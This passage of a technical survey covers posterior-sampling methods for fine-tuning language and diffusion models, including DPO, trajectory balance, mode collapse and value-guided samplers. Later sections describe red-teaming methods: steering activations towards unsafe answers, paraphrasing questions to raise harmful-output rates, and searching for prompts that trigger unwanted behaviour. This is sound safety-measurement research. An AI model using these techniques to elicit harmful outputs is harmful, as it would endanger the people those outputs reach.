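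This update looks like a policy gradient with the importance weight w in place of the reward, so Korbak borrows the baseline from reinforcement learning. The average weight under q is 1, so replacing w with w − 1 reduces noise without adding bias. Unlike an ordinary reward, the weight depends on the model. An output that q already produces more often than p* gets a weight below 1, and the update makes it less likely even if its reward is high. Once q matches p*, every weight is 1 and the updates stop.

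Generative distributional control trains with this loss. It requires the target's probabilities only up to a constant, plus an estimate of Z from the importance weights, so the target does not have to come from a reward. Korbak describes distribution matching as strictly more general than RLHF. Because Z depends on the prompt, each prompt needs its own estimate.

Filtering is a simple special case in which the developer uses rejection sampling to enforce a hard constraint, then fine-tunes the model on the accepted outputs. When valid outputs are rare, nearly every early batch contains only outputs with zero weight. Policy gradients have the same problem because nearly every early reward is zero.

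### Trajectory balance: samples from any source

At the optimum, log q(x) equals log p0(x) + r(x)/β − log Z for every trajectory. The third family penalises violations of this equation:

(log Ẑ + log q(x) − log p0(x) − r(x)/β)²

Training adjusts both the model and the estimate Ẑ to minimize a loss. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* calls this loss a path consistency loss. It is known as trajectory balance in work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models trained to sample objects in proportion to a reward.

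The equation must hold for every trajectory, so the samples can come from any source and need no importance weights, as long as together they cover what the target can produce. They can be old outputs, human-written text or the results of a slow particle search. If a search finds one correct proof, the developer can train on it many times. Another version of the equation covers only part of a trajectory and compares learned soft values at the two ends of that part. The one-step version is the soft Q-learning loss described earlier, with the fine-tuned model's probabilities added.

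When the samples come from q, the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss with respect to the model's parameters is twice that of KL(q, p*), and log Ẑ acts as a baseline. Trajectory balance then has no advantage over a policy gradient. Its advantage is that it can also train on samples from other distributions.

*Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (2024) extends the loss to diffusion models under the name relative trajectory balance. The ratio q/p0 becomes a product over denoising steps, and a single Ẑ is used for all starting noise, which is exact if the sampler is memoryless. The paper proves that the objective leads to the correct posterior without training data or the gradient of the reward. It tests the method on classifier-guided images, filling gaps in text with a discrete diffusion model, and text-to-image generation. In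 continuous control, the method achieved state-of-the-art results on benchmarks that provide only recorded behaviour.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The same equation can be solved for the reward:

r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p0(x)) + β log Z

Any fine-tuned model is therefore the exact optimum for some reward, which one can read off from its probabilities. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes that people prefer response x to response y with probability sigmoid(r(x) − r(y)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. Replacing p* with the model q gives the loss

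−log sigmoid(β log(q(x)/p0(x)) − β log(q(y)/p0(y)))

where x is the response that people preferred. The only samples it needs are the recorded pairs, so the model generates nothing during training.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It can fall while both responses become less likely, if the probability of y falls by a larger factor than that of x. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared. The gap can also be very large. At β = 0.1, a 90% preference for x requires the odds of x against y to rise by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

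DPO compares whole responses, but the solution also implies a value for every token. By the exact step rule,

β log(p*(x_{t+1} | x_t)/p0(x_{t+1} | x_t)) = V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) − V_t(x_t)

In the two-token example, the target raises the probability of b as the first token from 50% to 79%. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.46, which is also the difference between the soft value after b (2.31) and the soft value at the start (1.85). In a perfectly trained DPO model, each token's log ratio would therefore measure how much that token contributes to the expected outcome. With limited data, the comparisons constrain only the sums of these log ratios over whole responses, and how the credit is divided among tokens depends on how the network generalises.

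*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) examines why learning a reward model and then running reinforcement learning often works better than DPO, even though the algebra suggests this two-step process is unnecessary. The paper's best-supported explanation applies to problems where checking an answer is easier than producing one. In these problems, a simple reward model is easy to learn from comparisons, and reinforcement learning has to consider only models that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches a larger space and so needs more data.

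### Adjoint Matching

Image rewards are usually neural networks, so they are differentiable, but policy gradient methods don't use their gradients. The traditional adjoint method differentiates the whole simulated trajectory with respect to the model's parameters. It can be unstable, and its simplest version uses a lot of memory. Another approach trains the drift by regression on weighted samples of the target, but the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the dimension.

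Adjoint Matching, the algorithm of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, is a regression without weights. With the added drift written as σu, the optimal control is u = σ∇log h_t. Differentiating the definition of h_t gives

∇log h_t(x_t) = E_p*[a_t | x_t]

where a_t is the gradient of r(x_T)/β with respect to x_t, computed through the base model's drift with the random noise held fixed. Each training step has four parts:

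1. Generate trajectories with the current model, using the memoryless noise schedule.
2. Compute the gradient of r/β at each finished image.
3. Carry it backwards through the base model, using a_{t−δ} = a_t + δ(∇b)ᵀa_t.
4. Treat the trajectories and gradients as fixed data, and reduce the loss ½ ∫ |u(x_t, t) − σ(t)a_t|² dt.

Least-squares regression learns the average of its target, so this would give the right answer immediately if the trajectories came from p*. They come from the current model, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is still the only stationary point of the expected loss. The traditional adjoint also includes terms from the control. These average to zero at the optimum, so they can be dropped, which saves computation and can reduce noise.

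They tested the method on a text-to-image flow matching model, with ImageReward as the reward and 40,000 training prompts. Each method had about the same training time. In the table, ClipScore measures how well images match their prompts, HPS v2 is a preference model not used in training, and diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt. All samples come from the deterministic sampler.

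| Fine-tuning method | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| DRaFT-1 (differentiates the last step only) | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Traditional adjoint, β = 0.00008 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching at the lower temperature slightly outscored DRaFT-1 and kept more diversity, but still lost about a third of the base model's. DRaFT-1 has no KL penalty, so it depends on early stopping to avoid losing more diversity.

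The temperatures are so low that these models are unlikely to have reached their targets. At β = 0.00008, an ImageReward difference of 0.001 changes the target odds by a factor of about 270,000. The exact target would put almost all its probability on a tiny set of top-scoring images for each prompt, so some of the remaining diversity is probably due to incomplete training.

### Does the direction of the KL cause mode collapse?

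Mode collapse means that a model produces only a few of the good outputs available. The common explanation is that RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(q, p*), rather than the forward KL, KL(p*, q). The forward KL is called "mode-covering" because it is infinite if q gives zero probability to anything that p* can produce. The reverse KL has no such penalty, so it is called "mode-seeking". *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives this explanation for RLHF and DPO, and *TMPO* (2026) gives it for diffusion models.

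The standard illustration fits a single Gaussian to a target with two equal clusters, say at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. Minimising the forward KL gives a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10, which puts much of its probability between the clusters. Minimising the reverse KL gives a Gaussian concentrated on one cluster. But *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) notes that this behaviour is typical when the model is less expressive than the target. A large language model is far more expressive than a single Gaussian and can represent many kinds of answer.

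The reverse KL penalizes a model for collapsing to a single mode, so *TMPO* goes too far in stating that there is no penalty. If p* has two equally likely outputs, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, for a model that always produces one of them, and zero for a model that produces both equally often.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target distribution p* is usually the cause of mode collapse. A sufficiently flexible model reaches p* under either divergence, so its diversity depends on that of p*. The diversity of p* depends in turn on the base model's odds between good outputs x and y, and on the factor exp((r(x) − r(y))/β) by which p* multiplies those odds.

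Suppose the base model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The table shows B's share of the correct answers under the target.

| β | A and B both score 1 | A scores 1, B scores 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 15% |
| 0.037 | 6% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 99.9% |

A remains 15 times as likely as B at every temperature β if their rewards are equal. When B has the higher reward, the two are balanced only in a narrow range of β, and A almost disappears below that range. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 between two equally likely answers changes their odds by a factor of about 10^43.

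Reversing the KL penalty between the model and the base model, to KL(p0, q), does not solve the problem. The optimum within the base model's range is then βp0(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one, so A is still 15 times as likely as B when their rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not, in general, minimise a forward KL to any fixed target, so the intuition that forward KL covers modes does not apply.

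Whether the equal-reward case counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. By that standard, the base model's correct answers are not diverse either. The posterior preserves the proportions of those answers, which was one of the main arguments for it, so it cannot explain why a trained model is less diverse than the base model among equally good answers.

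### Changing the target

The remedy is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good output and, within each batch, picks as the anchor z the good output that is most likely under the base model. Every good output x then receives the reward

r(z) + β log(p0(z)/p0(x))

At β = 0.1, answer B would receive 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or 1.27, which makes it exactly as likely as A. The new target gives all good outputs the same probability and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged.

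GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended requests. The table gives scores from a reward model not used in training and the average number of distinct answers.

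| Method | Reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO (a simpler policy gradient) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The evidence for greater diversity is mixed. The standard errors on the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, and semantic diversity remained below the base model's level. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a strong baseline, but broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

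MARA also removes the base model's influence over which good outputs appear. If a thousand sensible replies and a billion strange ones pass the threshold, the exact target puts nearly all its probability on the strange ones. Training is unlikely to reach this target, because it only adjusts the rewards of outputs that the current model produces. But the risk is greater with a learned reward, which may give some nonsense a high score.

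### Collapse on the way to the target

The target alone doesn't fully explain the results of the experiment with 1 and 2. Both numbers receive the same reward, so the optimum keeps the base model's odds between them. Unless those odds were already extreme, the runs that produced only one number had collapsed further than their target.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation based on the training dynamics. Under exact gradient ascent on the average reward, with one adjustable parameter per outcome, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

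d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average. If two answers are equally good, the likelier one therefore grows faster. Solving these equations for answers A and B, with all wrong answers treated as one outcome, shows that the odds rise from 15 to 1 to about 200 to 1 by the time the model is right 99% of the time. Adding a KL penalty moves the optimum back to 15 to 1. When β is small, however, the penalty has little effect on an answer that the model rarely produces, so training may end long before the odds recover.

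The paper tests its remedy, which divides each reward by the outcome's frequency, on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO and FlowRL, a method based on GFlowNets, each concentrated on one region, while the modified GRPO found all four. The distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. The test does not cleanly separate the effects of the training dynamics from those of the target, because all the methods used an entropy bonus. Some regions can be reached by many more paths than others, and a bonus for random actions can favour them even at the optimum.

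Other work on image models traces mode collapse to the reward. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* describes models that converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures, and attributes this to biases in the reward model. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues point to rewards that score each image separately and so cannot measure how similar the images in a set are. Both explanations fit GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, since at a low temperature even a slight bias towards bright pictures dominates the target distribution.

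The direction of the KL can still affect training. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's answers too random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a case where reinforcement learning, though supposedly mode-seeking, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL to the new data, and covering that data can draw probability away from what the model had already learned. Reinforcement learning can move one mode towards the reward and leave the others in place.

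## Measuring distance from the target and estimating rare harmful outputs

A sampler can have a high average reward without matching its target distribution p*. In the toy case with five outputs, always giving the same valid output got a higher average reward than sampling from p*. Because p* has an explicit formula, a developer can also measure how far a model's distribution q is from it.

By the identity behind the RLHF objective, KL(q, p*) equals log Z minus 1/β times the objective. The divergence in the other direction is

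KL(p*, q) = E_p*[log p0(x) + r(x)/β − log q(x)] − log Z

Estimating KL(q, p*) requires only samples from the model q, while estimating KL(p*, q), the mode-covering direction, requires exact samples from the target p*. Without log Z, a developer can rank models by KL(q, p*) but cannot tell whether even the best one is close to the target.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

Importance sampling and SMC both give an unbiased estimate Ẑ of Z, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log Ẑ gives a lower bound on log Z. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound for SMC, but computing it requires an exact sample from the target.

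For importance sampling, both bounds follow from comparing two ways of producing N texts. Under Q, the proposal q writes all of them. Under P, an exact target sample goes into a randomly chosen slot and the proposal fills the rest. The ratio of the two probabilities for a given set of texts is

P/Q = (1/N) Σ p*(x_i)/q(x_i) = Ẑ/Z

because each importance weight equals Z p*/q. Taking logs and averaging under each distribution gives

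E_Q[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(Q, P)

E_P[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(P, Q)

In the toy case, log Z is log 5, or 1.61. With the base model as the proposal, the bounds close in quickly.

| Samples N | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.64 | 0.07 |

For SMC, Q is a distribution over every token and every resampling choice. Under P, the algorithm must keep at least one copy of the planted text at each resampling step, as particle Gibbs does with its reference trajectory.

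The gap also limits the error in the text that the sampler returns. Picking one of the N texts with probability proportional to its weight gives the sampler's output under Q and an exact sample from p* under P. Applying the same selection rule to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them, so the sampler's divergences from p* in the two directions add up to at most the gap.

The upper bound can reveal regions that the proposal misses, even when the effective sample size is high. Adding an exact target sample from such a region raises the bound because the sample has a very large weight. But exact samples are available only for some targets.

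### Toxic stories, reviews and infilling

Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The target was the model's distribution over stories, conditioned on a classifier rating the story more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one such story.

Importance sampling from the base model generally found no qualifying story. SMC with the same proposal and learned twists brought the two bounds together, but only with many particles. When the proposal also used the twists, the bounds met with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no difference, because the proposal already contained the information in the twists.

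The next experiments used the bounds to compare training methods by the quality of a single sample. The toxicity target was softer than before. It multiplied the base model's probability by the classifier's probability of toxicity. In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium had to continue "I bought this" as a one-star review. In the infilling task, the story model had to write 15 tokens that led into ten given tokens. Each cell shows KL(q, p*), then KL(p*, q).

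| Training method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.93, 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52, 1.42 | 0.94, 0.81 | 31.35, 14.96 |
| Noise-contrastive estimation (SIXO) | 1.71, 1.98 | 0.73, 0.59 | 20.34, 7.43 |
| Classification (FUDGE) | 3.24, 2.00 | 1.01, 0.77 | 60.93, 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.27, 4.90 |
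| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.37, 14.07 |

On the toxicity task, PPO came closest to the target in KL(q, p*) and contrastive twists came closest in KL(p*, q). Each method minimises the direction in which it came closest. The choice of direction therefore made a measurable difference with these small networks, although the distributional policy gradient was nearly as close in both.

Infilling changed the ranking because exact target samples are easy to get. If the base model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact posterior sample given the last 10. The distributional policy gradient can train directly on these samples, and it had the lowest KL divergence in both directions. Contrastive twist learning still had to approximate its negative samples and did slightly worse than SIXO, which can draw them exactly. PPO trains only on its own outputs and did badly in KL(p*, q). Since importance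 sampling needs roughly exp(KL(p*, q)) samples, PPO's 14.07 corresponds to about a million samples and the policy gradient's 4.90 to about 130.

The task was also harder because one network had to handle every continuation. The results are averages over 2,000 continuations. Zhao and colleagues recommend the distributional policy gradient when exact samples are available and contrastive twists when they are not. The models were very small and the texts very short, so the ranking may not hold for larger models or longer texts.

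### Estimating the probability of a rare output

If the factor on p0 is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others, Z is the probability that the model produces a harmful output. Estimating Z is then a safety measurement. In a system that gives a billion answers a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per answer happens about a thousand times a day.

Plain sampling is too slow for estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that it needs about 10^11 texts to estimate a probability of 10^-9 to within 10%. It also usually underestimates the probability, even though its estimates are correct on average. With 1,000 samples and a true probability of one in a million, 99.9% of runs give an estimate of zero and the rest give at least one in a thousand.

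The ideal proposal is again p*, here the base model conditioned on the harmful event. For other proposals, Yang and colleagues split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance/Z² = (1/N) · [(1 − s)/s + χ²/s]

Here s is the share of the proposal's samples that contain the event, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal covers the ways the event can happen. This is zero if the proposal makes them all more likely by the same factor. A proposal that produces the event half the time and has χ² = 0 needs 100 samples for a 10% error, however rare the event is.

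In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built such proposals by steering a model's internal activations towards unsafe answers. To stay close to the original model, a proposal can mix the steered and original models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings by approximately minimising KL(p*, q).

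They first asked five safety-trained models the same 313 harmful questions, without disguising them. Another model judged the answers. The table gives the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
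| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have flagged some of these answers by mistake. A judge that flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63% of the questions even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, with the largest reduction in samples where those were rare. However, the brute-force runs used 10,000 samples, which is too few to check estimates far below 10^-4.

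Ordinary rewording changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one question was about one in a million, but the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. Testing one wording is therefore weak evidence of the risk in deployment. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst risk among 70% of the paraphrases from estimates for the other 30%. But the random split could put paraphrases of the same question in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting the risk of new questions.

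### Rarer events and the problem of coverage

Angell and colleagues needed examples of the unwanted behaviour to build their proposals, but these are hard to find when the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the model to increase a "surrogate", a differentiable score that should rise as the behaviour becomes more likely. For an agent that might gain elevated permissions and then delete data, the surrogate could be the probability of the delete command.

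The training objective subtracts a multiple of KL(q, p0), computed over the whole vocabulary at each token. The algorithm strengthens this penalty if the effective sample size of the weights falls below a set level. Penalising χ² directly would match the variance formula better, but the proposal rarely produces the outputs that contribute most to χ², so a batch of samples usually misses them.

Testing such a method requires events whose true probability is known. Yang and colleagues mainly used the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in a text. Its probability is easy to estimate accurately by adding up the model's probability of writing that token next at each step of an ordinary text, stopping when the token appears. Every text contributes to the estimate, even if the token never occurs.

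The tests covered more than 300 events of three kinds on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. For tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10^-7 were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. In the paper's comparison, a Markov chain method by Dorman and colleagues found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5.

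These results depend on a good surrogate. Suppose a failure can happen in two equally likely ways and the surrogate detects only one. Nearly every estimate will be about half the true probability, and the effective sample size will not show the error. The upper bound on log Z could reveal it, since half of the exact samples would be of the kind the surrogate misses, but exact samples of a one-in-a-billion event are not available. For harmful behaviour in realistic settings, there is usually no independent reference either.

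In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to diffusion models. They steer particles with a smooth version of the event and correct the estimate with weights. On a climate emulator, they estimated the probability of combined heat and drought in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For probabilities from 10^-3 to 10^-5, their method was 9 to 1,413 times as efficient as plain sampling. They also prove that, with ideal steering and a memoryless sampler, the remaining variance disappears. The method estimates probabilities under the emulator, so it does not correct the emulator's errors about extreme weather.

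### Searching over prompts

A search for prompts that lead to an unwanted behaviour can take the same form. The prior is a distribution over prompts, the evidence is that the behaviour occurs, and the target is

p*(prompt) = p(prompt) · p(behaviour | prompt) / Z

Here Z is the overall rate of the behaviour across those prompts. An optimiser searches for the single most effective prompt, however strange. The posterior favours prompts that are both effective and likely under the prior, and its samples show the different ways a failure arises.

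In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input leads a model to output a particular token, in the simple case where the model always writes its most likely next token. They sampled inputs from a posterior whose reward was that token's raw score, or logit. One method changed each input position independently, and the other used Metropolis–Hastings to account for interactions between positions.

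The experiments covered models with one, two and four layers, eight input distributions, and tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs, while each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Both posterior samplers beat the alternatives in overall accuracy. The Metropolis–Hastings version did better on larger models, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

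Importance sampling fails if it cannot find any input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton's extreme example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tested a method that splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them as if they were independent. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones and does not require finding a real trigger.

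The methods' ranking depends on how one scores their errors. Wu and Hilton's loss is p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which would not be available in practice.

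In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed that adjustment and used a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The posterior samplers then did poorly because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves activations towards the event through a series of intermediate levels. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied for lowest on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer auditing for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but it would produce too many false alarms in other uses.

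### Training against rare bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad output directly only when the model produces it. As the model improves, this happens less often, and progress on the remaining failures slows. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find those outputs. Its target is the current model q reweighted towards low reward:

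σ(x) ∝ q(x) exp(−r(x)/β)

The method, RePULSe, adds a term to the usual training loss to make samples from σ less likely under q. The second model learns by a form of contrastive twist learning so that it covers many kinds of bad output. Importance weights correct its samples. The target σ depends on q, so it changes as q improves.

The gradient of the added term has a simple interpretation:

E_σ[∇log q(x)] = ∇ log E_q[exp(−r(x)/β)]

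If σ were q conditioned on a bad output, the right side would be the gradient of the log probability of a bad output. Halving that probability would then lower the loss by the same amount whether it started at one in a hundred or one in a million. Halving it from one in a million would barely change an average reward. Wu and Hilton had proposed training a model to lower an estimate of its failure probability, and noted that with importance sampling over prompts this is essentially adversarial training. RePULSe does the same for outputs instead of prompts.

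In a small experiment, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the experimenters could calculate the exact probability of a completion containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Under standard methods, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

The larger tests used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with answers of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100. Training used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Every method drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off between the KL-penalised reward and the rate of very bad outputs when that rate was low. It also seemed more resistant to an automated search for adversarial prompts, though that test used only ten prompts.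 The same reward model guided training and identified bad outputs, so the tests do not cover harmful outputs that it fails to score as bad.

The advantage depended on training the main model nearly to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, training takes longer to converge, and RePULSe fell well behind standard methods that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to be harder when the starting model is already well trained, because it produces few bad outputs for the second model to learn from. At larger scale, the second model would be a hazard if it leaked, because it is meant to produce the outputs that the main model should avoid.

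## How value errors compound, and when exact sampling is intractable

A learned twist function is never exact, and single-text guidance relies on it at every token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show how a slight error can ruin a long text. A base model writes T tokens, each of them a, b or c with equal probability, and the constraint is that the text contains no c. Under the target p*, every string of a's and b's is equally likely. Suppose the learned estimate ĥ is too high by a factor of 1 + ε for every prefix that ends in a, and exact for all others. The guided sampler then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at each step, which is 52.4% instead of 50% when ε = 0.1.

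| Length T | Expected surplus of a's | Standard deviation of the number of a's | Total variation distance from p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to T, while the chance variation in their count grows only with √T. The distance from the target therefore grows like ε√T until it approaches its maximum of 1. At 1,000 tokens, counting the a's is enough to tell the sampler's text from a target text 77% of the time, even though ĥ is never more than 10% off at any length. The error accumulates because the sampler compares only the candidates for the next token, so it favors each new a by the same amount and no later step corrects the surplus.

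In their second example, the estimate ĥ for each prefix is the true value of the prefix without its last token. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and β = 1/T, so the target writes 1 about 73% of the time. The estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it is the same for both candidates for the next token, so the guided sampler behaves exactly like the base model. Its divergence from the target is 0.12 per token, or 12 for a text of 100 tokens.

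Errors do not compound in this way if ĥ is the exact twist function for some other reward. The samples then follow that reward's target distribution, and the only error is the difference between that distribution and the intended one. A network trained to output ĥ directly need not meet this condition, but the ratio of two language models' probabilities always does. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why such ratios seem to guide token choices better.

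Searching for the highest-valued prefixes can fail even when the values are exact. Suppose a text has 20 random bits. It earns a reward of 1 if the first bit and the last ten are all 0, 1/512 if the first bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. Halfway through, a prefix's value, which is its average final reward, is 1/1,024 if it starts with 0 and 1/512 if it starts with 1. Beam search with up to 512 beams therefore drops every prefix that starts with 0, and the text it returns earns only 1/512. Sampling in proportion to base probability times reward earns the full reward a third of the time.

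### A sampler that can erase tokens

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, is a random walk over partial texts that can erase tokens as well as add them. At a partial text x_t, it gives each possible move a weight and picks one in proportion:

- add a token to reach x_{t+1}: weight p0(x_{t+1} | x_t) ĥ(x_{t+1})
- erase the last token: weight ĥ(x_t)

The version in their proofs also stays where it is half the time, which guarantees that the walk settles down.

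In the example with a, b and c, VGB erases the last token 51.2% of the time if it is an a and 48.8% of the time if it is a b. The same error that makes VGB add too many a's also makes it erase them more often. In the delayed example, the walk erases a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time, so the late information still has an effect.

The finished texts have the right distribution because VGB is a random walk on a weighted tree. The tree contains all partial and finished texts, with a link from each text to every one-token extension. The link to an extension x_{t+1} has weight p0(x_{t+1}) ĥ(x_{t+1}), where p0(x_{t+1}) is the probability of the whole extended text. Multiplying VGB's move weights at x_t by p0(x_t) gives exactly the weights of the links at x_t, so VGB chooses links in proportion to their weights. Such a walk spends time at each text in proportion to the total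 weight of its links. A finished text has a single link, with weight p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) if the sampler uses the true reward there. In the long run, the finished texts it visits therefore follow p*, even if every intermediate estimate is wrong.

Errors in the value estimates still slow the walk down. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if ĥ is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth everywhere, and the final rewards are exact, the walk needs about T²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to come close to the target. The T² arises because the walk moves forwards and backwards about equally often. Even with perfect values, the walk ends at a finished text in only about one of every 2T runs, so repeating it until it does brings the total to about T³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts reduces the total to about T² again. For 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million steps,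 compared with a thousand for ordinary token-by-token generation.

The design generalises a walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate random sampling. If the base model is uniform and the reward is a constraint, h is the share of completions that satisfy the constraint, so estimating h is approximate counting.

A bound that holds for every prefix is hard for a trained network to satisfy. A second theorem requires only that ĥ/h and h/ĥ each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes drawn from the target, and it allows inexact final rewards. Its guarantee is weaker, and the number of steps grows as T⁵. Except for outputs that make up a fraction δ of the target's probability, VGB gives each output at least δ/(48T(1 + ε)²) of its target probability. When rewards are 0 or 1, drawing a number of samples proportional to T and keeping the best then achieves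 nearly the target's average reward.

The usual guarantees for regression are too weak for either theorem. Suppose the target is a single string of 60 bits, and ĥ is 0 on prefixes of up to 30 bits and exact on longer ones. The true value of the shorter prefixes is at most 2⁻³⁰, so the absolute error of ĥ never exceeds about one in a billion. But a sampler has to find the first 30 bits by chance, which takes about a billion attempts. Training on base-model continuations controls the average error over the base model's own prefixes, but a small average error is not enough either, because the target may depend on prefixes that the base model almost never generates.

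### Experiments with backtracking

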